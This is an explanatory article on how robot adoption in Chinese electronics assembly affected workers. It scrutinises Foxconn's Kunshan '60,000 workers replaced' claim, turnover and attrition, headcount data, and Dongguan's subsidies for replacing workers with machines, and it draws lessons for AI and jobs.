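# What happened to electronics assembly workers when robots arrived, and what it suggests about AI and jobs

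## Who assembles electronics and how robots take over the work

Electronics assembly is the work of turning circuit boards, screens, batteries and cases into finished phones, computers and other devices. More than 70 percent of the world's computers and electronics come from China, as Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2019) note in *The Rise of Robots in China*. Most assembly workers are employed by contract manufacturers, companies such as Taiwan's Foxconn that make devices for other companies to sell under their own names.

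Since about 2011, electronics makers have bought large numbers of industrial robots, which are programmable machines that handle, assemble, weld or move things. Many of the same firms have cut or moved their workforces, and many have said that workers would gain from the change. Their factories provide recent, large-scale evidence of what happens to ordinary workers when machines take over part of a job. That evidence is relevant to what artificial intelligence will do to office work.

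### How a phone goes together

*Maximizing the Use of Environmental Constraints* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2022) divides electronics manufacturing into four phases: module manufacturing, assembly, testing and packaging. Machines do most of the first phase, and people do most of the other three. To make a phone's circuit board, a placement machine sets tiny components onto a board, an oven melts the solder beneath them, and a camera checks the joints. The board then goes to an assembly line, where workers fix it into a case, fit the battery, plug in the cables, lay the waterproof seals, attach the screen and check for scratches. Each worker repeats one small step for a whole shift.

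Fang, Tao and Li (2026), in *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*, estimate that assembling a smartphone takes 70 to 80 steps, of which people still do about 50 to 55. The estimate is rough and thinly sourced, but the split it describes between human and machine work is well established. Machines took over steps where the parts are rigid and arrive in a known position. Many placement machines do only one job and are generally left out of robot statistics, so a factory can automate heavily without buying many robots. Factories first used robots to handle parts, load other machines, weld, and do dirty work such as polishing metal cases.

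Flat cables are an example of why the remaining steps are hard to automate. They bend when a gripper pushes them, and nearby components often block the camera's view of the socket. A worker can feel whether a cable is fully inserted and try again if it isn't, but software has to infer this from noisy force readings. Earlier automated methods succeeded in up to 97 percent of attempts, according to *Memory-updated-based Framework for 100% Reliable Flexible Flat Cables Insertion* (2025). If a phone had five such connectors, 97 percent reliability on each would leave about one phone in seven with a fault.

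Fang and colleagues calculate that a line of 50 stations, each 99 percent reliable, completes a full cycle without a failure only 60.5 percent of the time. If each station is 99.9 percent reliable, that rises to 95.1 percent.

Short product cycles are a second obstacle. Shi and colleagues report that reinstalling and reprogramming robots takes several weeks, and Fang and colleagues report that the changeover to a new phone model takes four to eight weeks. That is a large part of the selling life of a product with a yearly model, and a new hire can learn a single station much faster.

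Robots are taking over more of the work, though unevenly. The 2025 cable paper presents a method that inserted the cables with 100 percent success. *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (Choi, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine for a related job that "still depend[s] heavily on manual labor", but the machine is so far only a laboratory prototype. Cult of Mac relayed a 2024 report that Apple's head of operations had told managers to cut the number of workers on iPhone final assembly lines by as much as half over the following years. AppleMagazine reports that machines now fit metal brackets and flexible circuit boards, and that Apple dropped a plan to automate work on the iPhone 16's buttons because too many units came out defective. Both accounts are second-hand.

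### The people on the line

Most assembly workers are young migrants from the countryside. They live in factory dormitories or shared flats, and many plan to stay for months rather than years. Orders peak ahead of the autumn phone launches and the Christmas season, so plants hire heavily in summer and let numbers fall in winter. Agencies supply some of the extra workers and hold their contracts, so a factory can shrink without dismissing anyone. Chinese rules cap agency workers at a tenth of a firm's workforce.

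*Manufacturing Productivity with Worker Turnover* (Moon, Bergemann and colleagues, 2019) studied plants in China that do final assembly, testing and packaging for consumer electronics. Workers quit at a rate of more than 300 percent a year, so the plants had to replace the equivalent of their whole workforce about three times annually. The data cover 52,214 assembly workers and 509,498 worker-weeks, an average of just under ten weeks per worker. The nearest precedent the paper identifies is Ford in 1913, where turnover reached 370 percent before Henry Ford introduced the five-dollar day.

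This turnover is expensive. *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover* traced nearly 50 million devices back to the line and week of their assembly. Devices assembled in the weeks just after payday, when many workers quit, later failed 10.2 percent more often than those assembled in the weeks just before it. Moon and colleagues estimated by simulation that a well-chosen pay rise would cut the manufacturer's variable costs by up to 21 percent, even counting the higher wages. A firm in this position can raise pay to keep its workers or buy machines to do the work.

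Migrants come and go partly because of hukou, China's household registration system. Each citizen has a registered home, usually inherited from their parents, and access to many public services depends on it. A woman from a village in Henan can work legally in Shenzhen for ten years and still struggle to get a child into a state school there or qualify for subsidised housing. Migrants' teenage children often have to return to their home province to sit the university entrance exam. Many migrants therefore leave their children with grandparents. Smaller cities have loosened the rules considerably, but the largest still limit registration.

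Rural hukou registration also usually comes with a family claim to farmland and a house plot, so a migrant who loses a factory job has somewhere to go. Economists call such a fallback an exit option, and researchers have measured how it affects workers' attitudes to robots. A laid-off worker who returns to the village drops out of the city's data, which may make the city's average look better.

### Why Chinese firms bought robots

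The best early evidence comes from the China Employer-Employee Survey, which Cheng and colleagues used for their 2019 article. In 2016, surveyors questioned 1,115 manufacturers and 8,848 of their workers about the previous year. The survey that year covered only two provinces, coastal Guangdong and inland Hubei. Across the sample, 8.6 percent of firms used robots, but the share was above 20 percent in Huizhou, a Guangdong city where electronics is the main industry.

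The background was a shrinking supply of cheap labour. Urban wages grew by about 10 percent a year after inflation between 2005 and 2016, and the working-age population began to fall in 2015. To see which firms responded with robots, the researchers compared companies of similar size and capital per worker within the same industry and province. They stated each difference in standard deviations, a measure of spread:

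| Firm characteristic | Change in the chance of using robots |
|---|---|
| Wage cost per worker, one standard deviation higher | +3.1 percentage points |
| Voluntary departures, one standard deviation higher | +2.7 points |
| Manual work, one standard deviation more | +1.5 points |
| Routine work, one standard deviation more | +0.6 points (indistinguishable from zero) |
| State ownership | −4.2 points (imprecise) |

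The first two are large relative to the base of 8.6 percent. Size mattered more than either, as a one-standard-deviation increase in the number of workers was associated with an 8.3-point rise. When the researchers put all the factors into one calculation, the link with departures held up but the link with wages weakened.

Robots do not take over all repetitive work, contrary to a common assumption. Fitting phone components is highly repetitive, but the Stanford King Center's *Robot Inc* explains that it takes a dexterity machines could not yet supply at a reasonable cost.

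Government money played a part in robot adoption, but how large a part is hard to measure. In the sample, 15 percent of the firms with robots, or only about 14 companies, had received a subsidy specifically for robots. Some cities, such as Dongguan in Guangdong, went further and paid firms to replace people with machines.

Cheng and colleagues also concluded that robots had displaced few workers. They reasoned that robots would lead to dismissals, whereas resignations would lead factories to adopt robots, and they found that robot use was associated only with resignations. This is the weakest step in the article because the data come from a single year and cannot show whether the robots or the resignations came first. Factories can also cut many jobs without dismissing anyone if they don't replace workers who resign, and the average annual resignation rate in the survey was 31 percent.

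### How many robots there are

China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59 percent of the world total, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. Electronics and electrical firms installed 96,400 of them, more than any other industry and 16 percent more than the year before (Xinhua, *China remains world's largest industrial robot market*, 2026). China had 2,027,000 working robots in 2024 (IFR, *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots*, 2025). In 2016 it had 339,970.

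China's robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, depends on which count of workers is used. IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) put China's 2024 density at 567, third in the world. In April 2026, IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* put it at 166 for the same year, or twenty-second. The figure fell because the federation adopted updated official labour data, not because China had fewer robots. The two figures imply workforces of roughly 36 million and 122 million people. Older articles that rank China among the most automated countries use the smaller workforce.

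### What automation does to the demand for workers

Economists usually separate three effects, following the work of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for workers when machines take over tasks they did. The productivity effect is the rise in demand when cheaper production raises output, because the tasks that remain manual need more hands. Automation can also create new tasks, such as programming and repairing the robots. An invented phone line shows how they combine:

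| | Phones a day | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the robots | 10,000 | 100 |
| Robots take over 30 workers' tasks | 10,000 | 70 |
| Lower costs bring in a fifth more orders | 12,000 | 84 |
| The line adds 6 technicians | 12,000 | 90 |

Displacement removes 30 jobs, higher output restores 14 and new tasks add 6, so the line ends up with 90 workers instead of 100 while making more phones. Orders would have to grow by about 34 percent, rather than 20 percent, to bring the total back to 100.

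The number of jobs the robots eliminated depends on why orders grew. If the robots won the orders by lowering costs, the factory would have kept its original 100 workers without them, so they eliminated ten jobs. If orders would have grown anyway, because more people wanted phones that year, the line would have needed 120 workers without robots, so they eliminated 30. The factory's payroll is the same either way, and much of the debate in research on robots and jobs is about how to tell the two cases apart.

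Turnover then hides the job losses. At the rate Moon and colleagues found, a line of 100 people loses about six a week, so a manager can remove ten posts in under two weeks, and 30 in about six weeks, by not replacing people who leave, which is called attrition. The company can truthfully say that it dismissed nobody, and the people it would have hired the next month never learn about the jobs they missed.

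### Displaced, remaining and exposed workers

Claims about what robots did to "workers" can refer to three groups. Displaced workers lost a job because the work was automated, moved or ended. Remaining workers stayed in a factory that automated. Exposed workers live in a city with many robots, whether or not they have ever worked beside one. Researchers estimate a city's robot exposure, in robots per thousand workers, from its mix of industries and national robot use in each industry.

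The groups are easy to confuse because they overlap, and because the easiest data to collect leave out the people with the most to lose. A worker laid off from a Huizhou plant who then finds a restaurant job across town is both displaced and exposed. Cheng and colleagues drew their sample from factory staff lists, so their survey missed such workers. When they asked employees why they had left their previous jobs, only 2 percent blamed staff cuts, and another 14 percent cited a closure or restructuring. But everyone who answered had found another manufacturing job, so these figures exclude people who had gone back to farming or given up looking for work.

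Average pay can mislead even within one factory. Suppose that assemblers on the hypothetical line earn 5,000 yuan a month and the new technicians earn 8,000. Average pay rises 4 percent, from 5,000 to 5,200 yuan, although no assembler has had a raise and the line has ten fewer people.

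## Foxconn in Kunshan and the claim that robots replaced 60,000 workers

The best-known claim about displaced electronics workers concerns a Foxconn site in Kunshan, a manufacturing city near Shanghai. In May 2016 a local official said robots had cut the site's staff from 110,000 to 50,000, and news outlets around the world reported that robots had replaced 60,000 people. No one seems to have found out who the 60,000 were or what they did next.

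Foxconn is the trading name of Hon Hai Precision Industry, a Taiwanese company that Terry Gou founded in 1974. Hon Hai's *2022 Sustainability Report* (2023) estimates that the company makes nearly 40 percent of the world's electronic products.

### From the 2010 suicides to a million robots

From 2010 on, more than a dozen Foxconn employees in China died in apparent suicides, and activists blamed tough working conditions, according to AFP's *Taiwan's Hon Hai 2012 sales up* (2013). Most of the deaths were in Shenzhen, where the company's main campus employed about half a million people. Foxconn raised pay there and began building plants in cheaper inland regions. *Huge employer in China makes big step toward robots* (Christian Science Monitor, November 2011) describes the move inland and a new robot programme as parts of one effort to cut labour costs.

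Gou had announced the robots on 29 July 2011, in a speech at the Shenzhen campus. Chinese media reported that Foxconn, which then used 10,000 robots, would have a million within three years. That was about as many as were in use worldwide at the time. The company confirmed parts of the speech but declined to say how much automation it was aiming for, according to domain-b's *Foxconn to deploy over 1 million robots* (2011). The million figure therefore comes from press accounts of the speech, not from a published plan.

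Reports disagreed about what this would mean for workers. In October 2011, Fortune's *Foxconn to build an empire of robots* relayed an AFP report that robots would replace 500,000 people over three years. Later that year, according to wchung's *Foxconn to Add 300,000 Robots Without Layoffs*, Gou promised to add 300,000 robots during 2012 without cutting any of the 1.2 million workers in China. Both could be true only if Foxconn found other work for half a million people. According to the Monitor, the company said displaced workers would move up to more skilled, better-paid and more interesting jobs.

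Robotics specialists doubted the target from the start. Ren Luo, who directed a robotics centre at National Taiwan University, argued in NTU-iCeiRA's *The Road to Million Army of Robots* that each robot needs at least ten engineers to design, integrate and maintain it, so a million robots would need ten million engineers. That ratio is surely too high for a company that installs thousands of similar machines, though engineers were in short supply.

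By late 2016 Foxconn had about 40,000 robots in its Chinese factories and could build 10,000 a year, according to an interview with its automation chief, Dai Chia-peng, summarised in ChinaTechNews' *No More Humans* (2016). The 40,000 robots were 4 percent of the target, two years after the deadline. The count covers "Foxbots", which Foxconn makes itself, and may leave out machines it bought.

Meanwhile, some writers on automation were treating the promise as nearly fulfilled. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee wrote in their influential 2014 book *The Second Machine Age* that Foxconn had already installed hundreds of thousands of robots. But Holcombe, in *It will be some time before robots will replace Foxconn's workers*, found that analysts who followed the company thought it trailed its competitors in automation.

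Gou once predicted that robots would do 70 percent of Foxconn's factory labour within five years, then revised the figure to about 30 percent, according to MacSurfer's *Apple supplier Foxconn automates 60,000 jobs, but says quality, productivity will improve*. In May 2016 he said that machines would take over 47 percent of assembly work within a decade. That decade has passed, and Fang and colleagues roughly estimate that machines now do about 30 percent of the steps in assembling a smartphone.

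### What the Kunshan official claimed

The 60,000 figure comes from Xu Yulian, head of publicity for the Kunshan government, who told the South China Morning Post that robots had allowed the Foxconn factory to shrink from 110,000 employees to 50,000. Xu's statement didn't include a date for either number, so some of the drop could be seasonal, because Foxconn's plants hire heavily in summer and shrink in winter.

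Xu's job was to promote Kunshan, and the city government had reasons to want good news. An industrial explosion there had killed 146 people in 2014. *Rise of the robots*, the article by Zuo that carried Xu's statement, described a local government trying to reinvent its growth strategy with robots and start-ups. The publicity department also said that 35 Taiwanese firms, including Foxconn, had spent 4 billion yuan on artificial intelligence the year before. An official in that position would rather attribute a factory's shrinking workforce to new technology than to lost orders.

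Orders had fallen sharply. Kunshan once made up to 120 million laptops a year, but by 2016 it made 51 million, according to China Daily's *Foxconn replaces 60,000 workers with robots* (2016). That is a fall of about 57 percent, close to the 55 percent fall in Foxconn's staff. If Foxconn's output in Kunshan had fallen by the same proportion as the city's, and each unit had taken as much labour as before, the site would have needed about 47,000 people even without new robots.

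The close match is partly luck, because the laptop total covers the whole city and the peak of 120 million has no date. Kunshan also gained some new work. Circuits Assembly's *Workers at Foxconn Kunshan Plant Giving Way to AI* reports that it made about 20 million smartphones the previous year. If we crudely count a phone as equal to a laptop, the same calculation gives a site of 65,000 people. Lost orders would then account for 45,000 of the 60,000 jobs, leaving 15,000 for robots and everything else.

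Few of the articles that followed mentioned laptops, and the details changed as outlets copied one another. Circuits Assembly wrote that robots had replaced as many as 70,000 workers, although its own before-and-after figures differ by 60,000. Williams-Grut (2016), in *3 of the world's 10 largest employers are replacing workers with robots*, attributed the claim to a note from the brokerage CLSA. By December, Morris (2016), in *iPhone Manufacturer Foxconn Aims for Full Automation of Chinese Factories*, stated as fact that Foxconn had eliminated the jobs in March "thanks to automation". This repetition adds no evidence beyond Xu's one sentence. The nearest thing to confirmation from the company is the Dai interview. ChinaTechNews' summary of it says that Foxconn had cut 60,000 employees in Kunshan, but does not make clear whether Dai or the reporter supplied the number.

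### Foxconn's reply, and how many people it could apply to

In its statement published in the BBC's *Foxconn replaces '60,000 factory workers with robots'*, Foxconn did not dispute the headcounts. It agreed that robots were replacing "repetitive tasks previously done by employees", and said that training let its staff concentrate on higher-value work such as research and development, process control and quality control. It denied that automation meant long-term job losses and said it expected to keep a "significant workforce in China".

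The whole site had only 50,000 people left, so the reply can describe at most the remaining workers, not what happened to the 60,000. If one in ten of those who remained worked in research, process control or quality control, and former assemblers filled all those posts, that would be 5,000 places, or one for every twelve jobs that had gone.

Most assemblers also lacked the schooling for research. Hon Hai reported that about four in five of Foxconn's employees in China and Taiwan had a high-school education or less at the end of 2022. Process control and quality control were more realistic options, because a good assembler can learn to watch a machine or inspect its output. But quality control also includes ordinary line work, such as checking finished phones for scratches, so a transfer from fitting screens to inspecting them could fit the company's description without being a promotion.

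Foxconn documents a good deal of training. According to its *2017 Social and Environmental Responsibility Report*, its in-house university enrolled 5,997 new students that year and 4,667 employees earned degrees. The company then employed 988,000 people, so fewer than one in 200 graduated. At that rate, graduating 60,000 workers would have taken about 13 years, even if every graduate had been a displaced worker from Kunshan. In 2022 the university had 1,873 graduates.

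Hon Hai also reported an average of 75 hours of training per employee in 2022, but the average doesn't show whether assemblers learned to program robots or attended safety inductions. The useful figure would be the number of assemblers who moved into technical posts after robots arrived on their line, and their pay before and after.

Investors have asked for better data. EOS at Federated Hermes, which presses companies on behalf of shareholders, found in 2017 that Hon Hai tracked various workforce measures but disclosed none of them, and that the company recognised its staff turnover was high. Disclosure has improved since. In 2023 an EOS representative toured the Zhengzhou campus, slept in a dormitory of their own choosing and saw the job training centre. The visit is decent evidence about living conditions, but it doesn't show whether workers whose jobs were automated moved to better ones.

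Evidence from outside Foxconn suggests that retraining mostly reached people who already had a trade. For *Robot Threat or Robot Dividend*, Yu Huang visited a commercial robotics school in Dongguan in 2016. Its two-month course cost 6,000 yuan and its four-month advanced course cost 15,800 yuan. Most students were electricians or machine maintenance workers. One had left a job paying 7,000 yuan a month to enrol, and the school's director assured students they could earn more than 10,000 within a year of finishing. Huang thought assembly-line operators had little chance of doing the same. Only one of the eight Dongguan manufacturers in the study trained its workers, and the others were reluctant largely because of high turnover.

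Public retraining did not fill the gap. Huang quotes a Beijing newspaper commentator, Lijian Xing, who pointed out that local governments had no duty to retrain displaced migrants and saved money on schools, healthcare and housing when the migrants left. Engadget's *Foxconn replaces 60,000 human workers with robots* reports that two-thirds of Kunshan's 2.5 million people were migrant workers. Under the hukou system, Kunshan had little responsibility for displaced assemblers from other provinces.

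### Did anyone lose a job to a robot?

Dan Panzica, an analyst at the research firm IHS and a former Foxconn vice-president, gave Motherboard a different account within days of the original story. He said that Kunshan was an expensive place to hire and had few local workers, so Foxconn routinely moved people between sites. Many operators were temporary, and some were 17- or 18-year-olds who worked for a semester and went back to school. Panzica doubted that there had been a layoff, and argued that one on that scale was implausible because dismissing staff in China was difficult and expensive. In an update, he accepted that Foxconn did lay people off when projects ended, but saw "no way" that it had laid off 60,000 operators.

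Panzica also thought the robots had little to do with it. Foxconn typically combined several workers' tasks into one station with a robotic arm, and a person still loaded and unloaded the arm. That had been normal practice for years in India, Mexico and Brazil as well.

Panzica had inside knowledge of the company, but was reasoning from experience and had no figures for Kunshan. Panzica was also answering a narrower question than most readers had in mind, because all 60,000 jobs could have disappeared through attrition alone. At the turnover that Moon and colleagues measured in similar plants, a site of 110,000 people that stopped hiring would shrink to 50,000 in about fourteen weeks. Transfers would have kept some people employed, but only those able to move to another province.

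The robots may not have worked well either. Huang cites a 2017 Chinese report that Foxconn failed to put its Foxbots into widespread use on the Kunshan assembly lines because of frequent problems and breakdowns. That fits the general difficulty of automating assembly. Foxconn may still have used robots elsewhere on the site, such as in machining or polishing, and ChinaTechNews lists Kunshan among the places where it had deployed them. iClarified's *Foxconn Aims to Fully Automate Entire Factories in Three Phases* reported that even Dai, whose job was to automate the factories, said robots could not completely replace workers because people switch quickly between tasks. At the time Foxconn had ten fully automated production lines.

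The most likely explanation is that orders fell, the site stopped replacing many of the people who left, and robots took a minority of the lost jobs. This is an inference from city-level output and general turnover rates. Foxconn could settle the question by publishing the site's output, hiring and departures for the years before 2016.

Another, larger claim is that robots replaced 400,000 Foxconn jobs between 2012 and 2016. This is hard to reconcile with the company's other figures. With 40,000 Foxbots in place, each would have had to replace ten workers, more than the eight claimed for each robot at a much-publicised "workerless factory" in Dongguan. And in January 2015 Foxconn's spokesman, Louis Woo, told Reuters that the workforce had basically been stable for three years, according to iClarified's *Foxconn Expected to Shrink Its Workforce* (2015). If he and the 400,000 figure are both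 right, Foxconn either hired almost as many people as the robots replaced or lost most of the 400,000 jobs in the last two years of the period. The claim might still be true if it covers every kind of machine and counts tasks automated without subtracting new hiring, but then it would measure how much Foxconn automated, not how many jobs disappeared.

### What the company's headcount can show

People often cite a simpler statistic, that Foxconn's workforce has halved. Data trackers give about 1.29 million employees for 2012, and Macrotrends' *Hon Hai Precision Industry, Sponsored GDR* gives 633,167 for 2024, the latest year in its series. The table compares these figures with year-end totals from Foxconn's responsibility reports.

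| Year | Data trackers | Company reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | about 1,290,000 | |
| 2017 | | 988,000 |
| 2018 | 667,680 | |
| 2019 | 912,210 | |
| 2020 | 878,429 | |
| 2021 | 826,608 | |
| 2022 | 767,062 | 925,890 |
| 2023 | 621,393 | |
| 2024 | 633,167 | |

The two columns count different things. For 2022, the company's worldwide total is almost 159,000 higher than the tracker's number, which is close to the 771,096 people Hon Hai employed in China and Taiwan alone. The tracker's series also jumps by 37 percent between 2018 and 2019, apparently because it changed which subsidiaries it covers. If the gap was the same in 2024 as in 2022, the worldwide workforce was about 790,000. Foxconn has certainly shrunk, but the claim that its workforce halved probably comes from comparing a broad count with a narrow one.

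Comparing figures for China alone is safer. AFP put Foxconn's Chinese workforce at about one million in January 2013, and Hon Hai reported 764,044 at the end of 2022. That is a fall of roughly a quarter in ten years, though the first figure is rounded.

Robots are only one possible explanation even for that. Some of the work moved, and by the end of 2022 Foxconn had about 155,000 employees outside China and Taiwan, mostly in Vietnam, North America and India. Temporary staff made up 206,417 of the employees in China, or 27 percent, and their numbers rise and fall with the season. Hon Hai's chairman, Young Liu, wrote that the group employs more than a million people at seasonal peaks, so a count taken on 31 December leaves out tens of thousands of jobs that existed in October. The headcount also excludes outside contractors such as caterers and cleaners, so handing a canteen to another firm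 would lower it without removing any work.

The published turnover rates do not help much either. Hon Hai reported turnover in China of 5.56 percent for 2022, and new hires of 5.8 percent. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the company's statement to investors that its turnover was high, or with rates of 100 percent or more in comparable plants. They may be monthly rates, or they may leave out temporary staff.

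The effect of demand is the hardest to separate out. Revenue rose from NT$4.7 trillion in 2017 to NT$6.6 trillion in 2022, and to NT$8.1 trillion in 2025 according to Hon Hai's *2025 Financial report has been approved by the BOD* (2026). Automation could explain how revenue rose with fewer workers, but revenue per worker could also climb steeply with no new robots. A contract manufacturer's revenue can include the price of the components it assembles, and a server full of expensive AI chips brings in far more money per hour of labour than a phone does. In 2015, Woo told Reuters that headcount would fall, and the reported reasons were slowing revenue growth and labour costs that had more than doubled since 2010. Rising labour costs are a motive for buying robots, but also for moving factories and hiring fewer people.

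### Transfers onto the line, and robots since 2024

Some later complaints describe Foxconn moving workers in the opposite direction from the one it had promised. In March 2024 its Zhengzhou factory reportedly began a transfer programme called the "Wave Project", which allegedly forced employees from non-manufacturing departments onto production lines. Critics called the transfers disguised layoffs at a time of weak global demand for electronics, and workers protested at Foxconn factories in Langfang, Longhua and Zhoukou. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre summarised the Chinese-language allegations in an entry headed *China*. It invited Foxconn to respond in May 2024 and published its reply with the complaint.

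The accusation of disguised layoffs is about severance pay. Chinese employers generally owe it to workers they dismiss but not to workers who resign, so a company that wants fewer office staff can save money by offering them jobs they would rather resign than take. The complaint includes no claim that robots were to blame, but it suggests that moving staff between departments, which Foxconn presents as a benefit of automation, can also be a way to push people out.

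Foxconn's recent announcements about robots have mostly concerned quality and new products. In October 2026, Foxconn and the chip designer Nvidia announced that robots had raised the success rate of critical steps in assembling the GB300 NVL72, an AI computer the size of a server rack (Focus Taiwan, *Nvidia, Hon Hai use robots to improve GB300 assembly success rates*, 2026). This is a real advance because unreliable assembly kept robots off many phone lines, and one mistake on this product line can be very expensive. Robots had a smaller place at Foxconn's annual technology show in 2026 than in 2025, and the company emphasised industrial and medical machines over humanoid ones (Liao, *Foxconn charts its own path beyond humanoid robot hype*, 2026).

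Foxconn made a more concrete commitment on staffing in March 2026, when it published sustainability goals for the years to 2030. The goals include tighter management of labour dispatch, as agency hiring is called in China, and annual audits against the group's code of conduct.

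## Dongguan's subsidies for replacing people with machines

The government of Dongguan, a city of 10.5 million people between Guangzhou and Shenzhen, paid factories to replace workers with machines under a programme called "machine for man". The city made about a fifth of the world's smartphones in 2017, according to Xinhua's *The world's factory replaces men with machines* (2017). Researchers interviewed managers, officials and workers while the subsidies were still running, so much more is known about Dongguan's factories than about Foxconn's.

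### What the city paid for

The programme began in August 2014 with the Dongguan Municipal Government's *东莞市推进企业“机器换人”行动计划（2014－2016年）* (2014), an action plan for 2014 to 2016. It aimed to reduce staff, raise efficiency, improve quality and make work safer. The city wanted firms to complete 1,000 to 1,500 projects, mainly in industries such as electronics where work was repetitive, heavy or dangerous. It also wanted labour productivity at the larger manufacturers to rise from 80,000 yuan per worker to more than 110,000.

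Firms first bought the machines with their own money, a loan or a lease, and the city then paid back part of the cost or the interest. The fund was 200 million yuan a year, according to Sharif and Huang's *Upgrading the Workshop of the World*. For machines made in Dongguan, the city paid 15 percent of the investment, according to Song and Shen's *The Current Situation, Problems and Path Selection of “Machine Replacing People”*. A project could receive up to 3 million yuan, according to Zhang and Zhan's *Robotics industry to take off in Dongguan* (2015). The city favored local machines to build up its own robot industry, but Dongguan-made equipment made up only 18 percent of firms' investment in 2015.

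Firms filed 881 projects worth 7 billion yuan in 2015, and the fund's whole annual budget would have covered less than 3 percent of that cost. Each town's progress also counted towards its annual assessment on industrial investment, which gave local officials another reason to promote the programme.

The plan paid nothing to workers whose jobs would disappear. Its training measures were technician courses at local colleges, and courses and factory tours to convince managers that they needed to automate. At the end of 2015 the anthropologist Yu Huang presented early findings to a group of workers, who asked why the city subsidised firms but not displaced workers. In *Replacing Humans with Machines*, Huang quotes an official who later answered that people petitioned the government over unpaid wages and runaway bosses, but nobody seemed to have petitioned over being replaced by a machine.

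The fund totaled at most 600 million yuan over three years. If that money had instead gone to the roughly 200,000 workers the city later counted as replaced, each would have received at most about 3,000 yuan, less than one month's pay at the 2015 average local wage of 3,489 yuan.

### What the count of replaced workers measures

By January 2017, Xinhua reported, nearly 2,700 subsidised projects had brought in 76,000 machines and freed 200,000 line workers. *Robot Threat or Robot Dividend* gives 190,000 for early 2017, which is probably the same tally before rounding. Song and Shen and China Daily (2016) had published earlier official figures:

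| Period | Projects or firms | Workers replaced | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects filed in 2015 (Song and Shen) | 881 | 46,600 (estimated) | 53 |
| Firms applying by January 2016 (China Daily) | 1,032 | 71,000 (expected) | 69 |
| Projects funded by early 2017 (Huang) | 2,698 | about 200,000 | 74 |

The first two are forecasts of the projects' effects, and the third may be largely a sum of such forecasts. Firms that wanted a subsidy had reason to promise large savings. Song and Shen also warned that the agencies preparing firms' applications might falsify the paperwork. On the other hand, the count excludes jobs lost at firms that automated without a subsidy.

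It is also not a count of dismissals. The vice mayor told China Daily that only about 20 percent of the firms that automated had laid anyone off, and that some had hired more people. In a study Huang cites, 299 Guangdong manufacturers that had upgraded their technology had let go an average of 96 people each, or 9.58 percent of their staff.

Firms could also reduce their workforce without layoffs. Huang estimates that overtime made up about two-thirds of a Dongguan worker's monthly income. A manager could stop offering overtime and wait for people to resign, which avoided severance pay. The minimum wage was 1,510 yuan in 2015, so an average earner reduced to minimum basic pay would have lost more than half their income. The vice mayor's survey would probably have missed anyone who left this way.

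The vice mayor also said that laid-off workers could easily find new jobs, because the city had 1.2 job offers per job seeker. That average covers everyone looking for work, so it doesn't show whether a 45-year-old carpenter could find a job at the same pay.

### The "workerless factory"

The programme's showpiece was a factory owned by Everwin Precision Technology, a phone-parts maker that some reports call by its Chinese name, Changying. In 2015 state media described the plant as the first "unmanned factory" in Dongguan. The World Economic Forum's *This company replaced 90% of its workforce with machines. Here's what happened* later went further, reporting that the factory used to need 650 workers to produce mobile phones and that the company now employed only 60 people.

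The original claim concerned one task, polishing phone cases. China Daily's *Dongguan emerges robotics trailblazer* (2016) describes a workshop where 650 people had polished cases on ten conveyor belts, and a room next door where 60 robot arms now did the polishing with 30 people supervising. The company as a whole still had 24,298 employees at the end of 2020 and 29,805 at the end of 2024, according to Stock Analysis' *Shenzhen Everwin Precision Technology Employees*.

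The productivity figures came from the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. IEEE Spectrum's openly sceptical article, *Chinese Unmanned Factory Replaces Humans With Robots*, relayed that monthly output per person had risen from 8,000 pieces to 21,000 and that defects had fallen from over 25 percent to under 5 percent. The output figures imply a productivity gain of about 160 percent, not the 250 percent in many reports.

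These figures also don't fit the staffing claim. At 8,000 pieces each, 650 people make 5.2 million pieces a month, while 60 people making 21,000 each produce only 1.26 million. Either output fell by three-quarters, which nobody reported, or the count of 60 leaves out most of the people who kept the workshop running. Making 5.2 million pieces at the new rate would take about 250 people, a cut of roughly 60 percent. An Everwin manager told Shine, a Shanghai news site, that the company needed just under 200 workers to operate and maintain its robot arms, though that figure may cover other workshops.

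None of these reports explains what happened to the 650 polishers. Everwin could have moved many of them to other workshops, but Shine reported that the company had closed a staff dormitory while it waited for a shipment of robots.

### Inside the factories

Huang and Naubahar Sharif, a social scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, collected better evidence. In late 2015 they visited eight Dongguan firms that used robots and four that supplied them. The robot users included makers of metal parts, furniture, electronics, car parts and helmets, and half of them had received subsidies. Four of the firms had staffing figures from before and after automation, and these had cut workers per production line by 67 to 85 percent.

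Four firms are a very small sample, and they had all chosen to automate. The percentages describe production lines, not whole companies, so they can be much larger than the 9.58 percent in the study of 299 manufacturers. For example, a factory that removes 85 percent of the people from lines employing a tenth of its staff cuts its total workforce by 8.5 percent.

One factory cut each line from 20 workers to three and moved the others to quality control. Sharif and Huang considered those workers lucky, but warned that machines might soon take over inspection too. This has since happened in some places. In 2025 Sixth Tone's *In China’s Factory Belt, Workers Race to Survive the Robot Era* described a camera system from a Shenzhen company that checks 400 to 600 sealing rings a minute. The system needs two or three operators for a job that once took 10 to 20 workers with magnifying glasses.

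Sharif and Huang also interviewed people who had lost their jobs as a direct result of automation, which few other researchers have done. The interviews took place soon after the job losses, so they don't cover what those people were earning a year or two later.

### Skills, pay and bargaining power

Skilled workers suffered some of the clearest losses. At a factory that made bicycle helmets, learning to cut the ventilation holes took six months before robots arrived and three days afterward. Sociologists call this loss of skill deskilling. A proficient cutter had earned 5,000 yuan a month, well above the local average, and a veteran carpenter in the furniture trade earned 6,000 to 8,000. Huang found that employers often automated such jobs first, because these workers were expensive and could bargain.

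*From 'Labour Dividend' to 'Robot Dividend'* (Huang and Sharif, 2017) analyses the change using the sociologist Beverly Silver's distinction between two kinds of bargaining power. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when they are hard to replace because skills or workers are scarce, and workplace bargaining power when they can stop production. Huang describes a strike at a Dongguan door factory that shows how workers can lose both.

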